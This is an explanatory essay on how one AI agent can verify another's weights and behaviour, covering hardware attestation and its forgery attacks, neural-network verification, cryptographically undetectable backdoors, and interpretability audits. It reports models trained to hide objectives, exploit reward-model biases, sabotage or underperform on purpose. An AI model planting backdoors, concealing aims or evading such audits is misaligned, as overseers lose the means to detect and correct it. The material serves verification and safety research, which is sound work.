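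Several companies besides Apple already offer AI services built on TEEs, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Alibaba Cloud's Confidential MaaS. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisation used confidential computing (the industry's name for work in TEEs) in production, and another 57% said theirs was testing it.

These services mainly protect a customer's data from the company that runs the servers. Forough and colleagues found no widely established system that fully covers agents that call tools, keep memories and delegate work to other agents. If B passes part of its task to a third agent, for instance, A needs evidence about that agent too. Combining attestations along such a chain is still an open problem.

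### What the verifier has to trust

The chip maker is the first trust root. It certifies the signing keys, so a dishonest chip maker, or a thief who stole its root key, could certify a key held outside any TEE and use it to sign reports for any program. A government might also compel a chip maker to do this, which is a particular worry if B's firm and the chip maker are in the same country.

A must also trust the firmware and every piece of software inside the TEE. Reports include version numbers so that A can reject firmware with known flaws, but this doesn't protect A from unpublished flaws. A TEE that keeps outsiders from reading its memory directly may still leak information through timing and memory-access patterns. Some TEEs can be restarted from an old snapshot. B's firm might use this to repeat a negotiation until it liked the result, unless the software keeps a counter that the firm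 can't reset to an earlier value.

If compiling the published source code doesn't produce the attested hash, A also has to trust whoever compiled the program. Even if the hashes match, the code itself may be unsafe. For example, a wrapper that accepts a hidden command from B's firm will still have the correct hash after running that command.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers. If A requires all the reports to agree, B has to defeat every platform to forge a result. However, this puts the secret weights and questions in several places, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

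### Forged attestations

The last trust root is physical custody, meaning control over who can touch the machine. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a current Intel or AMD server could attack it with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers obtained a key that let them sign false attestations for any program. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the workload without any protection. On AMD machines, they broke confidentiality by extracting secret signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not report forging AMD attestations.

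*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a stronger attack, using parts that cost $159. After brief physical access to an Intel server on one occasion, the researchers could make their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. B's firm could use this attack to run *Decoy* while presenting a valid report for *Honest*.

Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will prevent physical attacks like those in *TEE.fail*, and they tell users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. This position is consistent, but many customers bought TEEs so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services whose users relied on attestation from machines that anyone could own. They also report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the underlying weakness in existing chips with an update. Sakurai considers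 it unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

The practical response is to check where a machine is. The organisation guarding the machine signs a certificate for the chip's unique identity number, and the verifier compares this number with the one in the attestation. In Sakurai's version, the check adds about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel and AMD chips. An attacker can't pass the check by forging a report with a key stolen from another chip, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the other chip's number. Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD issues special keys to registered cloud providers.

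### Diverted connections

An attacker can exploit another weakness without physical access. Most internet connections use an encryption protocol called TLS, and engineers have combined it with attestation so that a client can tell which program is at the other end. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found that two such designs, one from Intel and one a draft internet standard, allowed an attacker to divert a connection to another machine.

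Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and two colleagues then used a program for analysing security protocols to examine seven ways of tying the attestation to the opening messages of a connection. They showed that all seven failed. An attacker could make a client accept genuine evidence from one machine while its data went to another, so A could check *Honest* and then talk to *Decoy*. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems, although the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it extensively.

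Sardar's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) documents the response to the flaw. The researchers informed a vendor in October 2025, and the flaw received an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, declared its sample code vulnerable and archived it, and the draft standard was withdrawn by its authors. Edgeless Systems, which makes one of the affected products, published a warning that month.

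*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* is a reply by Van Lare (2026), who works for Anjuna, a vendor of confidential computing software. Van Lare argues that the flaw is in the connection protocol and doesn't affect the chips or their attestations. The proposed remedy is to attest each TEE first, give a secret only to those that pass, and build the connection from that secret, so that a machine that never passed can't connect. The argument is sound, and Sardar also assumes that the chips work. But the remedy doesn't protect against a forged attestation, since a machine that can forge one would receive the secret too.

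Sardar recommends attesting after TLS has agreed on its encryption keys, so that the evidence can refer to the actual connection. That proposal is still undergoing formal analysis. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a system that also ties attestation to the current connection, and its tests include mutual attestation. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) propose using the kind of privileged component that Omega uses as its monitor to protect the private key behind an attested connection.

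The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards for TLS, has set up a new working group on attested connections. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. Formal analysis should catch errors of this kind earlier, but it won't remove the need to trust the manufacturer. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency is among those questioning whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty.

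### When the prover owns the machine

Manufacturers designed server TEEs mainly for customers who rent machines in a data centre. The likely attacker there is a rogue employee or an intruder, who has to get past locks, cameras and colleagues. The cloud provider itself has physical access, but it would lose many of its thousands of customers if it were caught abusing that access.

If B's firm owns the server and keeps it in its own building, an attestation is good evidence that outside hackers or accidental mix-ups haven't changed what the server runs, but weak evidence that the firm hasn't. The firm can work on the machine for months without any risk of discovery, buy another if it damages the first, and needs to succeed only once. The parts cost only $159, although the work also takes skill. A certificate of the server's location doesn't help if B's firm issued it.

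A should therefore insist that B run in a data centre that neither firm controls, on a chip that the data centre's operator has certified. To cheat, B's firm would then need help from someone at the operator, a flaw in the TEE or a dishonest manufacturer. The choice of operator also matters to B, because someone there who broke the TEE could leak B's weights and attack data.

For the decisive answer, A could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof that B's committed network chose "share". The proof's soundness doesn't depend on the hardware, so it is just as convincing when it comes from a server that B's firm controls. But it doesn't cover the wrapper, the program that sends the data, which would still have to run on a machine that B's firm can't physically open.

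## Mathematical guarantees derived from a network's weights

Even if A, or an auditor it trusts, has B's true weights and good evidence that B uses them, tests on sample prompts can miss a backdoor. But the weights and architecture together form one long formula, and a proof about a formula can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the usual form of the problem. Given a network, a condition on the input and an unsafe condition on the output, the verifier has to decide whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. For A, the input condition would describe the situations in which A shares, and the unsafe output would be "withhold". The difficulty is deciding this without trying every input.

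### Bounds for a network with two ReLU units

A ReLU is a simple unit that outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a toy version of B's network receives one number $x$ between −1 and 1 and computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x+1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad s = 2h_1 - 2h_2 + 1.$$

It shares if $s$ is positive. The simplest method follows the range of each quantity through the network:

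1. $x + 1$ lies between 0 and 2, so $h_1$ does too.
2. $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.
3. $s$ is therefore at least 2 × 0 − 2 × 1 + 1 = −1 and at most 2 × 2 − 2 × 0 + 1 = 5.

Since the lower bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the network shares, although the network always does and $s$ never falls below 1. For $s$ to reach −1, $h_1$ would have to be 0 and $h_2$ would have to be 1, but the first happens only at $x = -1$ and the second only at $x = 1$. The method doesn't account for both units depending on the same $x$.

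A better method keeps $x$ in the formulas. Here $h_1$ is exactly $x + 1$, and $h_2$ never rises above $(x+1)/2$, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. So

$$s \ge 2(x+1) - (x+1) + 1 = x + 2 \ge 1,$$

which proves that the network always shares. Splitting the range also works. If $x$ is at most 0, then $h_2$ is 0 and $s$ is at least 1. If $x$ is at least 0, then $h_1$ is at least 1 and $h_2$ at most 1, so $s$ is again at least 1.

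*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines both improvements. It computes linear bounds on a GPU, adjusts the lines to tighten the result and, if that isn't enough, splits the problem into cases.

### Why the bounds loosen in larger networks

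Suppose $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1. One layer computes $a + b$ and $a - b$, and the next recovers $a$ as half their sum and $b$ as half their difference. Simple ranges give 0 to 2 for $a + b$ and −1 to 1 for $a - b$, and then −0.5 to 1.5 for $a$, which is twice as wide as the true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed range for $a$ is 1,024 wide, even though the network has left $a$ unchanged.

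Linear bounds are exact for this example. But every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative adds some slack to the bounds, and later layers can magnify it. Splitting removes the slack one unit at a time, but each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided units might require about $10^{15}$ cases.

Attention layers are harder still because they multiply uncertain quantities by each other. If both factors equal the same $x$ between −1 and 1, their product $x^2$ is never negative, but a method that tracks only each factor's range allows values down to −1. Each of the layer's several heads determines how much each token counts by turning such products into positive weights that add up to 1, a constraint that many methods also lose.

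*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three attention weights in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. A method that considers each range separately can't rule out a tie between the first two weights at 0.5. But attention weights must add up to 1, and the lower limits already do, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

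The contest's networks reflect these difficulties. One is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the programs try to prove that certain small changes to an image's pixels can't alter how it is classified. The two vision transformers, which use attention, have only two and three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of images correctly.

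Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their calculations. An input very close to the border between safe and unsafe can fall on either side, depending on the software. A should therefore ask for a proof with a margin, such as one that $s$ stays above 0.1. A also has to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program. The contest awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

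### Compact proofs

These methods usually cover a small region around one input, but A would prefer a guarantee about all the situations B may meet. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) was the first paper to derive such a guarantee from an understanding of how a particular network works.

They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention layer with a single head. There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they ran them all and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. Testing every input is a valid proof of accuracy, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs. Eight numbers would give about 280 trillion sequences.

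To find shorter proofs, the team worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies whatever it attends to. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this understanding. One shows that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on any sequence that combines them. Shorter strategies replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out does as much harm as possible.

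| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of the attention head | about 2 million | 70.2% |

In general, the shorter proofs guaranteed less. The details of the reasoning also matter, since the last figure drops to 34.9% without one trick for bounding sums.

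A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Each strategy comes with a theorem that the accuracy it computes never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are, so a poor explanation only lowers the computed accuracy. B could therefore supply the explanation, just as the supplier of proof-carrying code provides the proof, and A could run the calculation without trusting the explanation.

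Explanations in words do not offer this protection. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two teams studied the same model on the same task and produced explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a promising approach.

Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small, unexplained errors as a major obstacle. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, each of which is a much simpler matrix plus a small remainder. When the team bounded the remainders separately and assumed the worst combination, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors don't build up like this in the real network, but the team knew no way to show it without multiplying out the matrices. More layers make the problem worse. If each of 100 layers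 might enlarge an error by 10%, a proof has to allow for an error almost 14,000 times the original.

The team suggests that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case, where the remainders behave like random noise. That might be reasonable if the network's makers are honest, but it would be risky for A, because B's firm could hide a backdoor in the part of the network that the explanation treats as noise.

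Researchers have since found useful compact proofs for networks that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is the difficulty of writing such proofs, which people have so far done by hand. The paper explores building them from a crosscoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features. AI systems already write long formal proofs, so the labour may soon matter less, but they would still have to find a reason why the errors don't accumulate.

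### Proofs about parts of a network

Other recent work proves more modest claims. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. They typically find one by removing components as long as the rest still gives nearly the same outputs on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit's outputs differ from the full network's by no more than a set tolerance for any input in a region around the chosen images.

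They tested this on four small image networks, with 8 to 72 components to choose from. Circuits from the sampling method stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network. The proven circuits always stay within it and were only slightly larger. For the network with 72 components, the average proven circuit had about 19 components instead of 16, but finding it took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. A could study such a circuit in place of the network and know that its conclusions hold for the network within the region. A could still miss a backdoor that responds to inputs outside the region.

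Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to attention heads in language models. For a given sentence, they try to prove that a head keeps giving the most attention to the same token under any small change to the numbers that encode the sentence. Their method tracks the products and the rule that the attention weights sum to 1. The table shows how often their proof succeeded, how often an established linear-bound method succeeded, and how often a search for violations found none.

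| Model and layer | Proved | No violation found | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |

The changes for GPT-2 medium were half as large as those for GPT-2 small, and each sample still took about 45 minutes.

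Such proofs can reveal differences that ordinary inspection misses. An earlier study had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that detect repeated words. Under very small changes to 60 test sentences, one head provably kept its focus in all 60 and the other in only one.

However, A would learn little from these results about B's behaviour on other prompts. By the team's calibration, changes of the size used for GPT-2 small reach less than a tenth of the way to the nearest different token, so the region contains no sentence except the original. Beyond the first layer, the method also relies on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search through 450 cases found no false certificate, but none of those models was built to produce one. On the much smaller model BERT-tiny, the team covered a wider region, spanned by five paraphrases,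 and proved in 43% to 57% of cases that one head kept its focus.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine the substitute networks that researchers use to make a model's activity readable. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs a layer's activity from a few active features that people can label. If the reconstruction is inaccurate, an auditor may read the wrong labels. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved upper limits on this inaccuracy over regions that include reworded sentences, and used attacks to find lower limits. Both limits rose in later layers. Special training cut the proven limit by about 90% in one layer, but even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when the wording changed. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed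 its predicted next token 21% of the time.

Verifiers can't yet prove how the whole of GPT-2 would behave across a range of inputs. Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each block separately and then check that the outputs of one block always fall within the range of inputs assumed for the next. In their example layer, the assumed range was still about five times too small. It is much easier to prove what a network did with a single input. FlashProve has done this for a model with more than a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium.

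### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better verifiers will extend these methods to larger networks, but engineering can't remove a limit that comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can give certain networks a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to every weight.

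Their definition starts from an honest training algorithm, which produces a network $h$ that answers +1 or −1, say "share" or "withhold". A backdoor consists of two further algorithms:

- *Backdoor* produces a network $\tilde h$ and a secret key.
- *Activate* uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a slightly different input $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $D$, the difference

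$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the test can only ask the network questions. In the white-box version, it receives the complete network.

The black-box result applies to any network, while the white-box results cover two kinds of network with one hidden layer. One kind is trained on random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves, and the other is built from random ReLU units. Both white-box results rely on problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For the Fourier networks, these are problems about high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers also use for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

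The theorem also limits verification by bounds. Suppose an honest training method produces robust networks, meaning that no small change to an input can flip their answers, and an undetectable backdoor exists for that method. If A had an efficient, sound verifier that could prove the honest networks robust, it would always fail on backdoored networks, which are not robust. A could then detect the backdoor by checking whether the proof succeeds, which contradicts undetectability. Any efficient, sound verifier must therefore fail on nearly all the honest networks too.

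The 2022 paper did not show that the key gives its owner any special power. Ordinary networks also have inputs that a small change can push to the wrong answer, and for the Fourier networks an outsider can efficiently find more effective changes than the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make this criticism and, in July 2026, gave a result that avoids the problem. It covers networks with many layers that meet three conditions:

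- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- In the remaining layers, a small change in the input can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The key to this backdoor lets its owner change any input into a distinct one that the network treats as almost identical. Without the key, finding such a pair of inputs is infeasible under standard assumptions. The owner's advantage grows exponentially with the amount of compression.

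Even a test with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect the tampering, because honest and tampered weights follow nearly the same probability distribution. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100 and half of all networks are tampered with, a test would be right only about 55% of the time, ignoring the theorem's constants and logarithmic factors. Honest networks contain such pairs of inputs too, so finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it.

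### What a verifier can do instead

None of these theorems gives an undetectable white-box backdoor for an ordinary language model trained in the usual way. The July 2026 result requires a fixed random first layer, but language models' first layers are trained. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to some language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits and is far from practical. Other work from 2026 targets pretrained image classifiers, with weaker forms of undetectability. A can refuse the kinds of network known to be vulnerable, just as it can refuse programs that come without a proof, but B's firm might still know an unpublished technique.

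A backdoor is useless if B's firm can't supply the trigger. If a neutral party writes B's prompt and leaves only 20 yes-or-no fields open, there are about a million possible prompts, and a verifier with the weights can run them all on the hardware and software that B will use. This proves how the network behaves in every permitted case, whether or not it has a backdoor. The attack data wouldn't fit into such a prompt, but the decision whether to share may not require them.

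*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) shows that a verifier can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which means that a function's value at one point can be computed from its values at random points. For example, suppose a network should output $3x$ for any number $x$, and does so except at the trigger, $x = 5$. To get the correct output for 5, the verifier picks a random number, say 8, and runs the network on $5 + 8 = 13$ and on 8, neither of which is the trigger. The network outputs 39 and 24, and the difference is 15, which is correct.

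One version of the defence removes all backdoors if the correct answers come close to a function made mostly of a few simple wave patterns. Versions that need less computation correct the network's answers to particular inputs, with high probability. None of these versions needs access to the weights. However, the correct decisions for all possible English prompts are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern.

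Cruder remedies are less reliable. Adding random noise to the input can disrupt a trigger, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the defender has to know how much the trigger changes the input. If B's firm knows what noise to expect, it can prepare a trigger that survives it. Further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor either, since the team showed that one type persists through it.

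A verifier can rely on evidence of how the weights were produced instead of inspecting the finished network. A proof covering every training step would rule out these backdoors only if it also covered the random numbers, because in the white-box results a dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues list three solutions: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. They add that these solutions work only if the trainer provides computing power but does not design the training.

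## Auditing a network with interpretability tools

Nobody can yet prove how a whole language model will behave across many inputs. But an auditor who has B's true weights can collect evidence by running the network and inspecting every intermediate number it computes. The auditor can also change those numbers and see whether the network's answer changes. This is called white-box access, and the auditor may be a person, an AI system or a team of both.

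*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes interpretability work as a cycle. Researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what a part does, and test it against the network's behaviour. If the hypothesis fails, they revise it and test again.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer and predicts one fixed property, such as whether the model is lying. Suppose a layer has only two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which average (1, 4) in honest replies and (3, 2) in lies. Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives (2, −2), so a simple probe computes $2h_1 - 2h_2$. On average, honest replies score −6 and lies score 2, so the probe can use the midpoint, −2, as its threshold. A new reply with activations (3, 1) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as a lie.

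The auditor tests a probe on labelled replies that weren't in its training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested probes with at most 30,000 parameters on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on replies to prompts that told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They measured the probability that a probe gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5.

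The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 labelled replies and no access to the hidden layers. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.98 on the same number of replies and 0.92 on only 100. Nearly all of the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, with the average falling from 0.99 to 0.67 when they had full access and all the data. Probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on lies in which a model under pressure changed its usual answer. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. Recognising such an instruction would be little use to A if B's firm had trained its network to withhold information without one.

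Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe might reveal that B's network recognises A as a competitor, even if this has no effect on whether B shares.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe tests only for properties its designer thought to look for. Interpreting individual neurons is difficult because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

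A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. The few nonzero entries are the active features. Another language model labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the auditor gets a short list of topics that the network seems to be representing.

A transcoder also produces a list of features, but it predicts the output of one of the network's processing steps from that step's input. This lets the auditor trace how some features give rise to others.

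Both tools are separate networks that stand in for part of the audited model, so the auditor has to test how well they match it. The usual test compares the rebuilt activations with the real ones on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff also checked whether the features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In their example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen describe a pathogen, but the features for the same request with synonyms swapped in describe workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the labels would have blocked the original request and let the reworded one through.

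They measured overlap as the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in either. After they swapped one word for a synonym, the overlap in GPT-2's worst layer was 0.27, so only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed in the list. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.05, or about two features. GPT-2's transcoders were much steadier under a single swap, at 0.70 in the worst layer, but for the newer Gemma 2, sparse autoencoders did better than transcoders. Their proofs for one GPT-2 layer, described earlier, could guarantee only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features.

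Part of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since the single-word swaps also changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. An auditor can't tell from the overlap alone whether the model or the tool is unstable.

Ladner and Althoff also cite findings that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that labels for an untrained, random network score about as well as labels for a trained one. Even an accurate tool may lack a feature for the idea the auditor needs to find.

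### Interventions on internal activity

The auditor can test whether a feature matters by changing it. In activation patching, the auditor runs the network on two prompts, say one where B shares and one where B withholds. The auditor then copies the activations from one place in the first run into the same place in the second. If B now shares, the copied activations influence the decision. If nothing changes, the relevant information may be elsewhere or reach the output by more than one route.

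Steering is a cruder method that doesn't need a matched pair of runs. The auditor subtracts the activations for one kind of prompt from those for an opposite kind, then adds the difference to the network's activations while it processes a different prompt. A good test compares the effect with that of a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter an answer.

### Models that describe activations

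An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in plain English, and answers the question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by training copies of the models they wanted to study. They used about a million examples with known answers, such as the activations a model produces when it reads a film review, paired with the question of whether the review is positive.

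They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For models that followed hidden coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three tasks, a method that never looked inside the model did better by making the model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

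An activation oracle gives an answer even when it is only guessing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on the audited models' activations can also leave an oracle unable to detect the concepts it is meant to reveal.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words without needing a question about it. One model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports autoencoders for several Claude models, with rebuilt activations that captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the real ones.

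The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, converted the edit back into activations, and added the difference to the network. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the network was using.

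But training rewards only the match, so a false description is good enough if the second model can decode it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this on the small model Qwen2.5-7B by starting the training from deliberately false descriptions. The finished tool captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. More than 90% of the normal version's statements were also implausible. The tool for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, with 64% of its statements about a text's theme judged plausible, but only 24% of those about details.

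Those percentages cover statements about the text, which anyone can check. Because statements about the network's "thoughts" can't be checked as directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them with other methods.

### The 2025 auditing game

To test whether such tools work in an audit, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

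Three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This result suggests that access matters a great deal, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as the weights, so it doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for AI auditors in the same game. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had used the game while developing the agent, so both rates may be lower in a new case.

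According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the sparse autoencoder in that work helped only if its own training data included the documents about the invented study, so it may have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating training data. B's firm would probably not hand over its training data, and if it did, A would need evidence that the data were genuine.

In 2026 the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a natural language autoencoder trained only on general text, and the agent could then find the hidden objective without the training data. In a typical successful run, it got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations and found a reference to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

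However, the researchers had trained the tool on a layer where earlier work had already located the concept. A tool for a later layer described individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of B wouldn't know which layer to read and would have to try several.

### AuditBench

One auditing game can't show whether a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some versions on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations showing it. They also trained every version not to confess to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

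The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies with a forced beginning | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

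In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote the prompts. Without the helper, those tools were no better than ordinary chat, because the agent used them too little or chose poor prompts.

White-box tools helped on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for versions trained on documents with the weaker method of training against confession, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points for versions trained with the stronger method. On the hardest versions, trained on conversations with the stronger method, agents succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

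A good tool can still find behaviours that chat misses. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only in discussions of specific laws. In one version of the model, chat alone found it in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder found it in 8, and an activation oracle found it in 14. Two of the prompting methods found it in 15.

Another version gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this favouritism. The agent found it by making the model write user messages, in which fictional users said they worked at Anthropic. If B's firm had trained its network to withhold from a particular company, the same method might make it produce that company's name.

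The prompting methods don't examine activations, but they require control over the exact text the network receives. Customers of a chat service often don't have that control, while anyone with the weights does. So having B's weights could help A considerably even if A never used an interpretability tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use helpful evidence. In one case, features about the format of programming contests were a clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. More capable agents may make better use of the tools. Detecting some behaviours may also require access to a model's internals. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only question the models couldn't tell which ones were deliberately underperforming.

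### False alarms and clean results

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic and included two harmless versions as controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results.

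The human identified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over many conversations hid the clearest evidence. This audit used no interpretability tools, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence with only two harmless models, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

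How much A learns from a clean audit depends on how often the audit would have found a problem if there were one. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B's network has a hidden aim to withhold data, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit detects such aims 58% of the time, a clean result raises the probability that B is honest from 50% to 70%. At a detection rate of 22%, it rises only to 56%. Either probability is high enough for A to share under the payoffs in the data-sharing game. But if a lone sharer lost 10, A would need a probability of 92%, so the audit would have to catch about 91% of hidden aims.

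### A model's reports about itself

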